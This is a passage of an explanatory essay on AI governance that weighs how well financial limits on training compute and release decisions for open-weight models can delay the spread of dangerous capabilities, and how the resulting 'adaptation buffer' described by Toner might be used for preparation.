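Financial controls would have much less influence over volunteers who run published software on their own chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs $1.4 million, or $1,400 each if 1,000 participants share it. Many people could pay that from their wages, as members of the self-funded terrorist cells in Europe did. Paying the participants would create records, but if they were unpaid, their electricity bills might be the only financial record.

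### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model has already paid to train it, so its users don't have to, and they can adapt it with a small amount of further training. A financial control therefore has to take effect before the model is released. A lender could, for example, require a developer to keep its model private as a condition of a loan, but a developer with its own money could do without the loan.

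Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average on its index of capabilities. This is only a rough guide to the lag at the end of 2026, because developers of both kinds of model have since released much stronger ones. The lag in practical use may also be longer than the lag in test scores if some developers train their models for the tests.

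Companies can stay close to the frontier with far less money than its leaders spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length. R1 came close to o1 on several tests.

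People who can wait for a free model don't need to wait until they can afford to train one. If a free model follows three months behind, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop could reach anyone with suitable hardware long before the cost of training it fell to $1 million. This depends on a rich developer choosing to publish its model, so a few companies' release decisions may matter more than the cost of training.

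### What a delay could be used for

A temporary control can still be useful if people prepare for the capability before it spreads. Suppose a financial limit keeps every training run below $100 million, and a dangerous capability would cost $1 billion today. If the cost fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop below the limit after about two years. This would take about 15 months at a factor of 6 and seven months at a factor of 60.

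Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She suggests several ways to use it but does not say how long each would take, so the timings here are rough judgements. In three to six months, developers could test what a new model can do, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, and use the model to find and repair software flaws. Many operators would need longer to install the repairs.

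In one or two years, governments could stockpile protective equipment and require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers. Utilities could train staff and replace some of their most vulnerable systems. Developing new vaccines and drugs usually takes longer. The first Covid vaccines were authorised about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but they relied on years of earlier research and large amounts of public funding. A universal flu vaccine or antiviral drugs that work against many viruses could take much more than two years.

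Supporters of stricter controls doubt that such preparation will be enough. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. She accepts limited measures like these to gain time, but thinks trying to block access indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats preparation as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do.

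Toner also admits that her approach might fail if several dangerous capabilities appeared within a few years. Governments may also waste the time, as the White House did in 2025 when it missed its own deadline for a policy on dangerous biological research.
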